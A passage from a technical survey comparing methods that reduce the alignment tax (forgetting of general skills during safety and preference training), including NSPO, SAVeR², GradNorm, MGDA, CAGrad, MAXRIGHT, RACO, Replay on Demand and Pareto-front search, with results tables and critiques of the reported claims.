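Niu and colleagues compute the projection once, before training, and drop the KL penalty. In a true null space, where the eigenvalues are exactly zero, the guarantee would be stronger than OGPSA's because it would hold for steps of any size. If the updates to every layer stayed in such a space and nothing else changed, each layer would also pass the same activations to the next, so the projection would remain valid throughout training.

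Real activations leave little or no exact null space. The samples contain far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so general text uses nearly every direction at least slightly. The threshold determines which weakly used directions count as free. In Niu and colleagues' tests, lowering the threshold or raising the number of samples from 500 to 2,000 preserved more skill but weakened safety, while raising the threshold did the opposite. The developer still has to choose a trade-off between skill and safety, using the threshold instead of $\gamma$.

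The experiments used 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and took rewards from Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. For Niu and colleagues' results, the table shows the average percentage of harmful responses across seven safety tests and the average score across seven tests of general skill.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, harmful | Llama-3-8B, general | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, general |
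|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.7 | 43.6 | 10.7 | 58.9 |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.3 | 38.9 | 11.3 | 58.5 |
| DPO on safety and helpfulness labels | 8.8 | 39.4 | 11.9 | 58.9 |
| BFPO | 6.7 | 44.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 |
| NSPO | 3.1 | 43.0 | 3.2 | 59.1 |

NSPO produced the fewest harmful responses with almost no loss of general skill, but projection is not the only difference between it and the other methods in the table. NSPO trains on the model's own responses, using a classifier's score as the reward, while DPO learns from fixed preference pairs. The second DPO run mixes two kinds of preference label and includes no general text. BFPO, a preference method that trains on some general data, kept slightly more general skill than NSPO on Llama but was much less safe.

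An ablation better isolates the projection's effect. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but considerably reduced their general skills. Adding the penalty protected those skills but lost much of the safety, while NSPO came close to the better result on both. This is the strongest evidence for the method, though it includes only one setting of the KL coefficient, which the main text gives as 0.1 and the appendix as 0.001. Testing a range of coefficients would show whether NSPO balances safety and skill better than GRPO does at every setting. Niu and colleagues also didn't test GRPO with general data mixed in.

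The projection made each training step 5% slower on Llama and 8% slower on Qwen than GRPO without the KL penalty. Standard GRPO was even slower, because the KL penalty requires running the reference model.

Another team's test found no advantage for NSPO over ordinary GRPO. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared NSPO with GRPO using a reward model that judges responses against a written safety policy. On Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO averaged 43.58 on general skills with a harmful response rate of 8.15%, while GRPO averaged 43.62 with a rate of 7.50%. GRPO was also slightly safer on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with general scores equal to or above NSPO's. The two methods used different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projection. Projection also had little loss to prevent on Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 43.79 and dropped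 only 0.17 points under GRPO.

Wu and colleagues ran these baselines to promote their own method, which trains the model to match the predictions it makes when the safety policy is in the prompt. The method uses responses the model generates during training and does not use projection. It scored 44.58 on general skills, with 6.95% harmful responses. This result fits the earlier evidence that the source of the responses has a large effect on forgetting.

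### SAVeR² and the choice of reasoning problems

SAVeR², the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues, trains reasoning models with GRPO on safety and reasoning problems together. A language model grades each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether anything in it is harmful, whether the answer follows from the reasoning, and whether it offers useful advice. When the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, the method follows CORD's rule with reasoning protected, which amounts to a temporary increase in the reasoning weight $\beta_1$. (The paper's pseudocode leaves the reasoning gradient out of the final update. Run literally, it would use the reasoning problems only as a constraint.)

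SAVeR² adds a way to choose the problems. At each step, it draws a pool of candidates, estimates how much the safety step would raise the loss on each, and keeps those with the smallest rise. It gets each estimate from the slope of the problem's loss along the safety gradient, which avoids storing a separate gradient for every problem. The selected problems' gradients conflict less with the safety gradient, so the projection removes less of it.

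This selection seems to work against the purpose of the projection, because it drops the problems the safety step would harm most. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$, two problems have gradients $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and $\beta_1 = 1$. With both problems, the average reasoning gradient is $(0, 0.8)$, the combined gradient is $(1, 0.8)$, and the first problem's loss falls at a rate of 0.04. If the method keeps only the second problem, the combined gradient becomes $(1.6, 0.8)$ and the first problem's loss rises at a rate of 0.32. The estimates are also likely to be very noisy, since SAVeR² generates only four responses per problem and the cosines in *GradAlign* were unreliable even with 32.

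On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SAVeR² raised the average safety score from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average general score slipped from 65.50 to 64.82. An ablation on the same model shows what each part contributed to math and code:

| Training | Math-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.80 | 39.76 |
| Without reasoning data | 90.60 | 30.13 |
| With reasoning data, no projection | 90.60 | 32.53 |
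| Full SAVeR² | 93.06 | 33.73 |

Math performance recovered completely only after Sun, Liu and colleagues added the projection, and code performance did not fully recover even then. On the 166 LiveCodeBench problems used, the projection gained two, but ten of the 66 that the starting model solved remained unsolved. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method effectively eliminates the tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues varied the weights of the safety rewards but report no sweep of $\beta_1$, the fixed weight on the reasoning data, so a larger value might have worked equally well.

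They also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, an unusually large model for this kind of experiment. Its combined score for safe reasoning and safe answers rose from 47.11 to 78.40, while its general-knowledge score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

### Skills outside the reference data

A projection can only protect skills that the reference data cover. SAVeR² protected math and code, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. Adding harmless requests to the training data, with a separate reward, lowered the rate to 22.33%. Wu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with NSPO, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for answering harmless requests from 94.4 to 84.8.

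OGPSA's ablations show the same dependence. After SFT on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 0.79 without projection, 1.16 with a reference set for helpfulness alone, and 3.70 with one for truthfulness alone (HaluEval). Grade-school math problems worked nearly as well, at 3.44, although they contain hardly any of the facts that SimpleQA tests. HaluEval and the math problems both have definite answers, so they may protect the model's tendency to commit to an answer more than its knowledge.

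Each OGPSA dataset also supplies only one direction, the average gradient over all its examples. As with A-GEM, one skill can therefore get worse while another improves. A developer could add a direction for every language and subject, but each one would remove more of the safety gradient.

### Curvature and drift

OGPSA's guarantee ignores curvature, which matters most for skills the model has already learned well. Near a minimum of the reference loss, the gradient is almost zero, so it is a poor guide to which movements are dangerous. For example, if the reference loss is $50x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$ and the model is at $(0, 0.1)$, the gradient is $(0, 0.1)$. OGPSA then blocks movement along $y$ and allows any movement along $x$, even though a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along $x$ and by at most 0.015 along $y$.

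NSPO is less exposed to this problem because the eigenvalues of $KK^\top$ measure how much each layer's output would change if the weights moved in a given direction, whether the movement is large or small.

Sun, Liu and colleagues state the remaining risk for SAVeR² as a bound. If the reasoning objective's curvature never exceeds $L$, the total loss of reasoning performance over $T$ steps is at most

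$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t^2\, \lVert \tilde g_s^t + \beta_1 g_r^t\rVert^2$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\tilde g_s^t$ the projected safety gradient. As with other curvature damage, a lower learning rate shrinks this bound, and it helps with or without a projection. The proof also assumes exact gradients, whereas training uses noisy estimates from small batches.

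Reference gradients go out of date as training changes the model. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed OGPSA's directions only once, Qwen's SimpleQA score was 1.50 after DPO and 1.02 after SFT, about the same as with no projection. Refreshing the directions every ten DPO steps raised the score to 2.91, and refreshing them every five raised it to 3.35. Adam's rescaling and momentum can weaken the protection even between refreshes.

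Refreshing also helps with curvature, but only after some damage has occurred. In the example, once the model has moved to $(0.1, 0.1)$, the reference gradient is $(10, 0.1)$, and a refresh would block nearly all further movement along $x$. It would also block movement back toward the minimum, because OGPSA removes the component along the reference gradient whatever its sign and never adds the reference gradient to the step. A replay term would use that gradient to bring the model back.

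## Weights that change during training

A fixed mixing weight makes replay count as much at the first step, when the model has forgotten nothing, as at the last, when it may have forgotten a lot. Several methods instead change the weights during training, based on the size of each loss, the length of each gradient, or the gradients' lengths and the angles between them. Most of these methods come from computer vision, where one network may have to estimate depth and label objects in the same photograph.

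### Weights from the losses

Uncertainty weighting treats a task with a large remaining error as noisy and gives it less weight. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) describes each weight as ending up roughly proportional to $1/\mathcal{L}_i$, so the weighted gradient scales as $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i/\mathcal{L}_i$. Multiplying a loss by ten then leaves its weighted gradient unchanged, which would remove the confusion over units that makes the coefficient of 27.8 in PPO-ptx hard to copy.

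The rule needs losses with a meaningful zero, though. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the best RLHF model unchanged but would change the weight. The DPO loss does have a floor at zero, but it starts at 0.69, while the loss on web text might start at 2 and has little room to fall. If the DPO loss halves and the text loss stays at 2, the relative weight of the text also halves, so replay weakens just as the model moves away from its starting point. In a toy regression problem, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues saw the weights grow too fast as the losses fell, which acted like a rising learning rate, and performance soon got worse.

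### GradNorm

Their own method, GradNorm, adjusts the weights until the weighted gradients have chosen lengths. Write $G_i = \lVert w_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i\rVert$ for the length of one weighted gradient and $\bar G$ for the average length. The target for each loss is

$$G_i \;\to\; \bar G\, r_i^{\,\alpha}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\mathcal{L}_i(t)/\mathcal{L}_i(0)}{\text{average of } \mathcal{L}_j(t)/\mathcal{L}_j(0) \text{ over all losses}}$$

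The ratio $r_i$ is above 1 for a loss that has fallen less than average since the start. The developer chooses $\alpha$, which sets how strongly the method favors such a loss. With $\alpha = 0$, all weighted gradients should have the same length. Each training step goes like this:

1. Compute the losses, the gradient lengths and the targets.
2. Take a small gradient step on the weights to reduce $\sum_i |G_i - \bar G\, r_i^{\alpha}|$, treating the targets as constants.
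3. Update the network using the current weights.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of losses, which prevents the drift that uncertainty weighting suffers from.

GradNorm usually measures the gradients only in the last layer that all tasks share. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, this added about 5% to training time.

The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes the aim as balancing the pace at which tasks are learned. This aim suits language modeling poorly because the model has already trained on trillions of tokens to minimize that loss. Suppose the DPO loss has halved and the language modeling loss has risen by 1%. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value used on NYUv2, GradNorm would make the weighted language modeling gradient 2.9 times as long as the preference gradient, because the language modeling loss appears to be lagging. Uncertainty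 weighting would instead halve the relative weight of the language modeling loss. Neither rule accounts for how low each loss can go.

The NYUv2 results also show how much the changing weights contributed. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues averaged each weight over a GradNorm run and trained a new network with the weights fixed at those averages. Lower values are better in every column.

| Weights | Depth error | Segmentation error | Surface-normal error |
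|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| GradNorm, changing | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
| GradNorm averages, held constant | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

The constant weights did slightly better on two of the three tasks and worse on depth. Most of the benefit on those two tasks therefore came from finding good constants, which GradNorm did with little compute.

### MGDA

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, uses the angle between gradients as well as their lengths. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. At every step it finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

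$$\min_{w}\; \Big\lVert \sum_i w_i\, g_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } w_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If the shortest average of the gradients is zero, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point and training stops. Otherwise, a small descent step along that average lowers every loss. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) derives the same rule by solving for the step that makes the slowest-falling loss fall as fast as possible, with a penalty on long steps.

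For two losses, the weight on the first gradient is

$$w_1 = \frac{\langle g_2 - g_1,\; g_2\rangle}{\lVert g_1 - g_2\rVert^2}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Take the preference gradient $(1, 0)$ from the earlier example and make the language modeling gradient three times as long, at $(-1.8, 2.4)$. The numerator is 10.8 and the denominator 13.6, so the preference gradient gets a weight of 0.794 and the language modeling gradient 0.206. The combined gradient is $(0.42, 0.49)$. Its inner product with each of the two gradients is 0.42, so both losses fall at the same rate.

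MGDA gives the shorter gradient the larger weight because the shortest weighted average of the two lies closer to it. This helps when the longer gradient is long only because of how its loss is scaled, as when one loss sums over more tokens. But a short gradient can also mean that the model has nearly finished learning that task. In the earlier toy problem, the model starts at the minimum of the language modeling loss, where that gradient is zero, so the shortest average is also zero and MGDA never updates the model. A real pretrained model is not exactly at a minimum, but MGDA's combined gradient is never longer than the shorter of the two gradients. Early in preference training, when a developer most wants the model to change, most of the weight could go to the language modeling gradient.

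The units of the losses still matter. Summing the language modeling loss over a 2,048-token document instead of averaging it multiplies the loss by 2,048, which makes its gradient much longer and its weight correspondingly smaller. MGDA then leaves that loss almost flat and uses the step to reduce the preference loss, because a tiny fall in the original language modeling loss now counts as a large one. To first order, MGDA never raises either loss, but the units determine how much each falls relative to the other.

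MGDA tends to give a noisier objective less weight, because sampling error makes its gradient longer. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* cites a 2022 demonstration that MGDA can fail to converge when it uses gradients from small batches.

Any minimum of a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, even if the tasks compete. Sener and Koltun therefore go too far when they motivate MGDA by arguing that a weighted sum is valid only when tasks do not compete. A developer can also adjust a fixed weight to get a different compromise, whereas Peitz and Hotegni point out that with MGDA one usually can't determine which compromise training will reach.

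### CAGrad and Nash-MTL

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, keep the developer's chosen compromise as the goal and change only the route to it. Their method, CAGrad, starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for a direction $d$ that does more for the objective making the least progress:

$$\max_{d}\; \min_i\; \langle g_i, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to } \lVert d - g_0\rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert$$

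The solution adds a correction of fixed length to the average gradient:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\, \frac{g_w}{\lVert g_w\rVert}$$

Here $g_w$ is another weighted average of the gradients, with weights that minimize $\langle g_w, g_0\rangle + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\lVert g_w\rVert$. This minimization has only one unknown per loss, but like MGDA it normally needs a separate backward pass for each loss. Setting $c = 0$ gives ordinary gradient descent, and a very large $c$ gives MGDA's direction.

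For the same two gradients, the plain average is $(-0.4, 1.2)$, which raises the preference loss. At $c = 0.5$, the correction is entirely along the preference gradient, so the step becomes $(0.23, 1.2)$ and both losses fall.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues introduced Nash-MTL in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022). As *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) explains, the method picks the direction that maximizes the product of the tasks' rates of improvement, where each rate is the inner product of that task's gradient with the step.

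The table rescales each rule's weights to add up to 1 so that they can be compared. With two losses, Nash-MTL gives both weighted gradients the same length, as does GradNorm with $\alpha = 0$ once its weights have settled, so the last row applies to both methods.

| Rule | Equivalent mixing weight $\gamma$ | Fall in preference loss | Fall in language modeling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | −0.4 | 3.6 |
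| MGDA | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.51 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

For these gradients, any constant $\gamma$ between 0.2 and 0.56 would lower both losses. Like projection, the rules set $\gamma$ to different values within that range and recompute it for every batch.

The theory behind CAGrad limits how it could reduce the alignment tax. For smooth losses, exact gradients and $c$ below 1, Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary descent on that loss does. They note that $g_0$ can be the gradient of another objective, so a developer could use the PPO-ptx loss with its own $\gamma$. Any lasting advantage over a fixed weight would then have to come from faster training or from reaching a better stationary point when there are several, both of which are possible. On a two-parameter test problem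 with a steep valley, ordinary descent got stuck from two of five starting points and CAGrad from none. Later comparisons on standard multi-task benchmarks found much less benefit over tuned fixed weights.

### Alternating between SFT and DPO

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied changing the loss weights while training language models, using an SFT loss instead of the loss on pretraining text. They first show that training on DPO and then SFT can fail however long it lasts. For a simplified model whose output probabilities depend on fixed features, they construct two datasets that pull the parameters in different directions. For every relative weight on the two losses, the weighted loss ends a constant amount above its lowest possible value. The proof covers DPO followed by SFT and establishes only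 that such datasets exist. It supports training on both losses together, which a fixed weight already does.

Their first method, ALRIGHT, chooses one loss at random for each step, DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise. The expected gradient is

$$\lambda\, g_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\, g_{\text{SFT}}$$

so on average ALRIGHT is fixed weighting with $\gamma = (1-\lambda)/\lambda$. Fernando and colleagues prove that its gap to the best weighted loss shrinks to zero, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Random switching adds noise, and the match with fixed weighting is only approximate under Adam.

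MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that lags further behind its best achievable value. It compares

$$\lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{DPO}}) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\lambda)\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}})$$

and trains on whichever is larger. The starred values come from separate runs on each loss alone. Subtracting them solves the problem that GradNorm has with a loss that is already near its floor. With $\lambda = 0.75$, training pushes toward a point where the SFT loss is three times as far above its best value as the DPO loss is.

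The team trained Llama-3-8B on human preference pairs and on instructions with GPT-4 answers. Each cell below gives the model's percentage accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, followed by the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to the one people had chosen in the dataset. The sequential runs divided four passes over the data between SFT and DPO in matching proportions.

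| Training | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.18 / 57.19 | 72.80 / 65.62 | 72.68 / 59.38 |
| Plain mixing | 73.45 / 81.88 | 73.40 / 84.22 | 72.29 / 88.42 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.66 / 88.28 | 72.65 / 85.78 | 75.50 / 87.34 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.35 / 86.56 | 73.42 / 86.09 | 74.24 / 83.75 |

All three joint methods beat sequential training by a wide margin on win rate, but the adaptive one, MAXRIGHT, has no clear lead over the other two. Its win rate was 4.7 points higher than plain mixing's at one setting, 1.9 higher at another and 4.7 lower at the third. ALRIGHT has the same expected gradient as plain mixing, yet the two differed by as much as 6.4 points on win rate and 3.2 on MMLU, so differences of this size are weak evidence for or against adaptive weights. Averaged over the three settings, ALRIGHT outscored MAXRIGHT on both measures.

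MAXRIGHT did better on training losses. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it always ended closest to the "ideal point", where both losses equal the best values from separate training. This measure suits MAXRIGHT, which works directly on the gaps between the losses and those best values. ALRIGHT with an extreme $\lambda$ is supposed to end far from the best value on one of the two losses.

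The other claimed advantage is lower time and memory use. Plain mixing took up to 53% longer than sequential training with Pythia and up to 58% longer with Llama, while the alternating methods added little time. Fernando and colleagues argue that mixing also needs more memory, because it holds the intermediate results for both losses at once. They report that GPU utilization rose by up to 37% with Pythia and 7% with Llama, but utilization doesn't measure memory. PPO-ptx avoids most of the memory problem by computing its two gradients one after the other. A mixing step also processes data for both losses, so some of the extra time goes into computing a less noisy gradient.

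MAXRIGHT requires more computation than ALRIGHT because it needs the two separate runs beforehand and regular evaluations of both losses. Evaluating at every step made training slow, and evaluating every 1,000 steps made the model swing between the objectives, so the main experiments used an interval of ten steps.

### RACO

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, apply CAGrad to models that must satisfy two kinds of preference, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each objective has its own DPO loss, and neither is language modeling. Their method, RACO, replaces CAGrad's average gradient with a weighted sum of gradients, using weights chosen by the developer.

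They found that the correction often favored the objective with the smaller weight so strongly that it undid the developer's choice. RACO therefore clips each correction weight so that it can't exceed the developer's weight for that objective. For example, if the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.1 and 0.9, the clipped correction weights are 0.1 and 0.2. The second objective's correction weight is then twice the first's instead of nine times. RACO then restores the correction to its full length, so clipping has no effect if the whole correction already goes to one objective, as in the CAGrad example above.

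Chen, Li and colleagues tested five weights for each method, which makes their comparison with fixed weights better than most. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to write summaries that were both good and short, and RACO gave a better trade-off than either a fixed weighted sum of DPO losses or AMoPO, an existing adaptive method. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was also the longer one. On such a pair, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and the held-out scores for quality and brevity always add up to 1. Any joint improvement in those scores must therefore come from pairs where the better summary is also the shorter one.

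The safety results are less clear. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO's win rates against the baselines ranged from about 43% to 79%, depending on the model and weights. The percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons each, which would give a standard error of about 4 points, so several results are close to a tie. RACO also has a setting, $c$, which the researchers tuned separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

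Like CAGrad, RACO provably converges to a stationary point of the fixed weighted loss. Its advantage in these experiments therefore reflects the path training takes, and longer runs of the fixed-weight baseline could narrow the gap. A similar experiment on the alignment tax would replace one preference loss with the loss on pretraining text and measure general skills.

### Replay on Demand

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting directly and used it to decide how much old text to replay. *Replay on Demand* is about continued pretraining, in which a model learns from a new body of text, here legal documents or German. Both losses are language modeling losses, so the experiments involve no preferences. The method changes the mixture of data in each batch, which has a similar effect to changing $\gamma$:

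1. Before the main run, train a specialist on the new text alone, and record its loss on every block of that text. Record the original model's loss on every block of old text.
2. At each step, draw twice as many blocks as the batch can hold, half new and half old.
3. Score each new block by the current model's loss minus the specialist's, which estimates how much is left to learn. Score each old block by the current model's loss minus the original model's, which measures how much the model has forgotten.
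4. Train on the half with the highest scores, whatever the mixture.

At the first step the model has forgotten nothing, so all old blocks score zero and the batch is almost entirely new text. Replay increases as the model starts to forget, reaching 19% to 32% of the batch toward the end of training. The method also varies which old text it repeats. In German training, it sampled the web text most prone to forgetting at up to 2.1 times the normal rate and used less of the math textbooks, which the model retained well.

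Thede and colleagues compared the method with three fixed replay shares for each kind of new text, trained on the same number of tokens. The table pairs the method with the fixed share closest to its own. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Model and new text | Replay | Loss on new text | Rise in loss on old text | Benchmark points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | Fixed, 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
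| | On demand, 21% | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | Fixed, 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| | On demand, 24% | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | Fixed, 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | On demand, 16% | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, German | Fixed, 17% | 1.863 | 0.036 | 9.0 |
| | On demand, 18% | 1.859 | 0.028 | 10.7 |

Replay on Demand did better on both losses in every row. On benchmarks, which are closer to what the alignment tax measures, it did better with Nemotron and worse with Qwen. In the Nemotron German runs, a fixed share of 32% nearly matched it on forgetting (0.077 and 4.9 points) but learned less German. Each result comes from a single run, and Thede and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences.

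The Qwen results probably reflect the choice of old text. Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so the team used Nemotron's. A model can lower its loss on another model's corpus by learning that corpus while losing skills of its own, and the forgetting score doesn't capture those lost skills. The paper suggests scoring old text by the KL divergence from the original model instead, but does not test this. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked on a borrowed corpus and a next-token loss did not, which supports the idea.

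An ablation tested whether the changing share of replay mattered by fixing it at its average and using the same scores to select old and new blocks separately. The model learned less and forgot more than when old and new blocks were selected together. This supports a varying weight better than anything in the SFT and DPO experiments, although selecting the blocks together also changes which ones the model sees.

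However, the share may not need to respond to the model's own forgetting, since a schedule fixed in advance worked at least as well in one test. The team recorded the batches that Replay on Demand chose for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained the 9-billion-parameter model on the same sequence. The larger model lost 5.2 benchmark points, compared with 6.1 when it chose its own batches, and learned German about as well.

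The method also takes more computation than its token count suggests. Scoring twice as many blocks as it trains on adds roughly two-thirds to the computation for each step, if a forward pass takes a third of the computation of a full training step, and the specialist needs its own training run. The recorded schedule avoids this extra computation for the larger model. In German, training the fixed mixtures for up to about twice as many tokens did not give them a consistently better trade-off.

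### Setting a limit on forgetting

Replay on Demand can compare its two scores because both are in the same units, loss per token. A preference loss has different units, so using the method in RLHF or DPO would require a conversion factor, and that factor would be another mixing weight. The forgetting score could still be useful on its own. Peitz and Hotegni describe a standard alternative to weighted sums, the $\epsilon$-constraint method, which optimizes one loss while keeping the others below chosen limits. A developer could apply it to PPO-ptx by allowing the loss on pretraining text to rise by at most $\epsilon$ and adjusting $\gamma$ during training:

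$$\log \gamma \;\leftarrow\; \log\gamma + \kappa\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta_0) - \epsilon\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the model before preference training and $\kappa$ sets how fast the weight $\gamma$ adjusts. The weight rises while forgetting exceeds the limit and falls while forgetting is below it. If training settles at the limit, $\gamma$ stops changing and the gradients balance as they would under a constant weight of that value. A fixed weight could reach the same compromise, but here the developer could specify it as a limit on forgetting, such as a rise of 0.02 per token, instead of sweeping $\gamma$.

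## Weight sweeps, Pareto search and model averaging

Training with a limit on forgetting still produces only one model. A developer who allows the language modeling loss to rise by 0.02 per token can't tell whether allowing 0.03 would have raised the preference score a lot or hardly at all. To find out, the developer needs several models at different points on the trade-off between the two objectives.

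### Drawing the curve

In a weight sweep, the developer trains a model for each of several values of $\gamma$, starting from the same checkpoint, and plots each model's preference score against its general skills. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates approximate the Pareto front.

Fernando and colleagues trained twelve Llama-3-8B models on SFT and DPO, and only three are on the Pareto front, two from ALRIGHT and one from plain mixing. Luck probably helped those three. Because a front keeps only the best runs, noise makes it look better than it is, and a method with twenty runs will tend to show a better front than an equally good method with five.

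A sweep also lets developers choose the best setting in hindsight, while a developer who can do only one run has to guess it beforehand. Thede and colleagues compared Replay on Demand with a sweep of fixed replay shares, and they call picking the best share afterwards an "oracle-like choice".

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced models, because a small change in $\gamma$ can change the model a lot in one range and very little in another. Peitz and Hotegni describe a kind of bisection that chooses the weights adaptively to spread the models more evenly.

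### A model that no weighted sum selects

Suppose training could produce three models, with each loss measured from the best value it can reach alone:

| Model | Preference loss | Language modeling loss | Sum, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Sum, $\gamma = 1$ | Sum, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

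B is on the Pareto front because neither A nor C dominates it, but no value of $\gamma$ selects it. A has a lower weighted sum than B whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.67, and C has a lower one whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.6. B lies on a concave stretch of the front, above the straight line from A to C, and minimizing a weighted sum does not select such points.

Chebyshev weighting replaces the sum with the larger of the two weighted gaps:

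$$\min_\theta\; \max\big\{\, w_1(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{pref}}),\;\; w_2(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} - \mathcal{L}^*_{\text{LM}}) \,\big\}$$

With equal weights of 1, A and C both score 1.0 and B scores 0.7, so B is best. MAXRIGHT, which trains on whichever weighted gap is larger, is essentially gradient descent on this score. A constraint can also select B, which has the lowest preference loss among models with a language modeling loss of at most 0.8. But the developer would need a proper constrained optimizer, because raising and lowering $\gamma$ until the loss meets the limit would swing training between A and C without settling on B.

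Concave stretches may be uncommon in RLHF with large models. A model that gave every text the average of the probabilities A and C give it would dominate B. The language modeling loss and the KL penalty are convex in the probabilities, and the expected reward is linear in them, so each of this model's losses would be at most the average of A's and C's, which is 0.6. A concave stretch can appear only if the network can't represent such a mixture or training fails to find it. This argument doesn't cover the DPO loss, which is not convex in the probabilities.

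### Searching for the whole front

Pareto search aims to find many points on the Pareto front in one procedure. One approach trains several networks at once and confines each to its own region of the trade-off, for instance where the preference loss is about twice the language modeling loss. Within its region, each network follows MGDA's common descent direction.

Another approach maximizes hypervolume, the area between the points found and a poor reference point. With a reference of $(1.2, 1.2)$, models A and C cover an area of 0.36, and adding B raises it to 0.45, so points on concave stretches can increase the hypervolume.

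Peitz and Hotegni also cover methods that scale badly. Evolutionary algorithms combine pairs of networks at random, which they call close to hopeless with so many parameters. Continuation methods step along the Pareto front from one starting point, but they need second derivatives. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the matrix of second derivatives has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train one model that takes the weight $\gamma$ as an input. For each batch, training samples a value of $\gamma$, supplies it to the model and minimizes the corresponding weighted sum. After training, the user moves along the curve by changing the input. However, one network has to represent every trade-off, and if its training objective is still a weighted sum, it misses concave parts of the curve.

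Published uses of Pareto search on a preference reward and a pretraining loss are hard to find and may not exist. The potential benefit for two objectives is modest, because training ten language models jointly takes about as much compute as a sweep with ten weights, and the sweep needs no new software.

### Averaging two models

Model averaging draws a curve from a single training run. If $\theta_0$ denotes the parameters before preference training and $\theta_1$ those after it, the averaged model is

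$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives another model that only has to be evaluated. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that performs badly, but averaging tends to work when one network was trained starting from the other, because the loss often stays low along the line between them.

A simple case shows why the exchange can be favorable. Suppose the language modeling loss is lowest at $\theta_0$, the preference loss is lowest at $\theta_1$, and both are quadratic. Averaging the two models with weight $\alpha$ on $\theta_1$ then causes $\alpha^2$ of the full forgetting and leaves $(1-\alpha)^2$ of the original preference loss. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the averaged model keeps 75% of the preference improvement with 25% of the forgetting.

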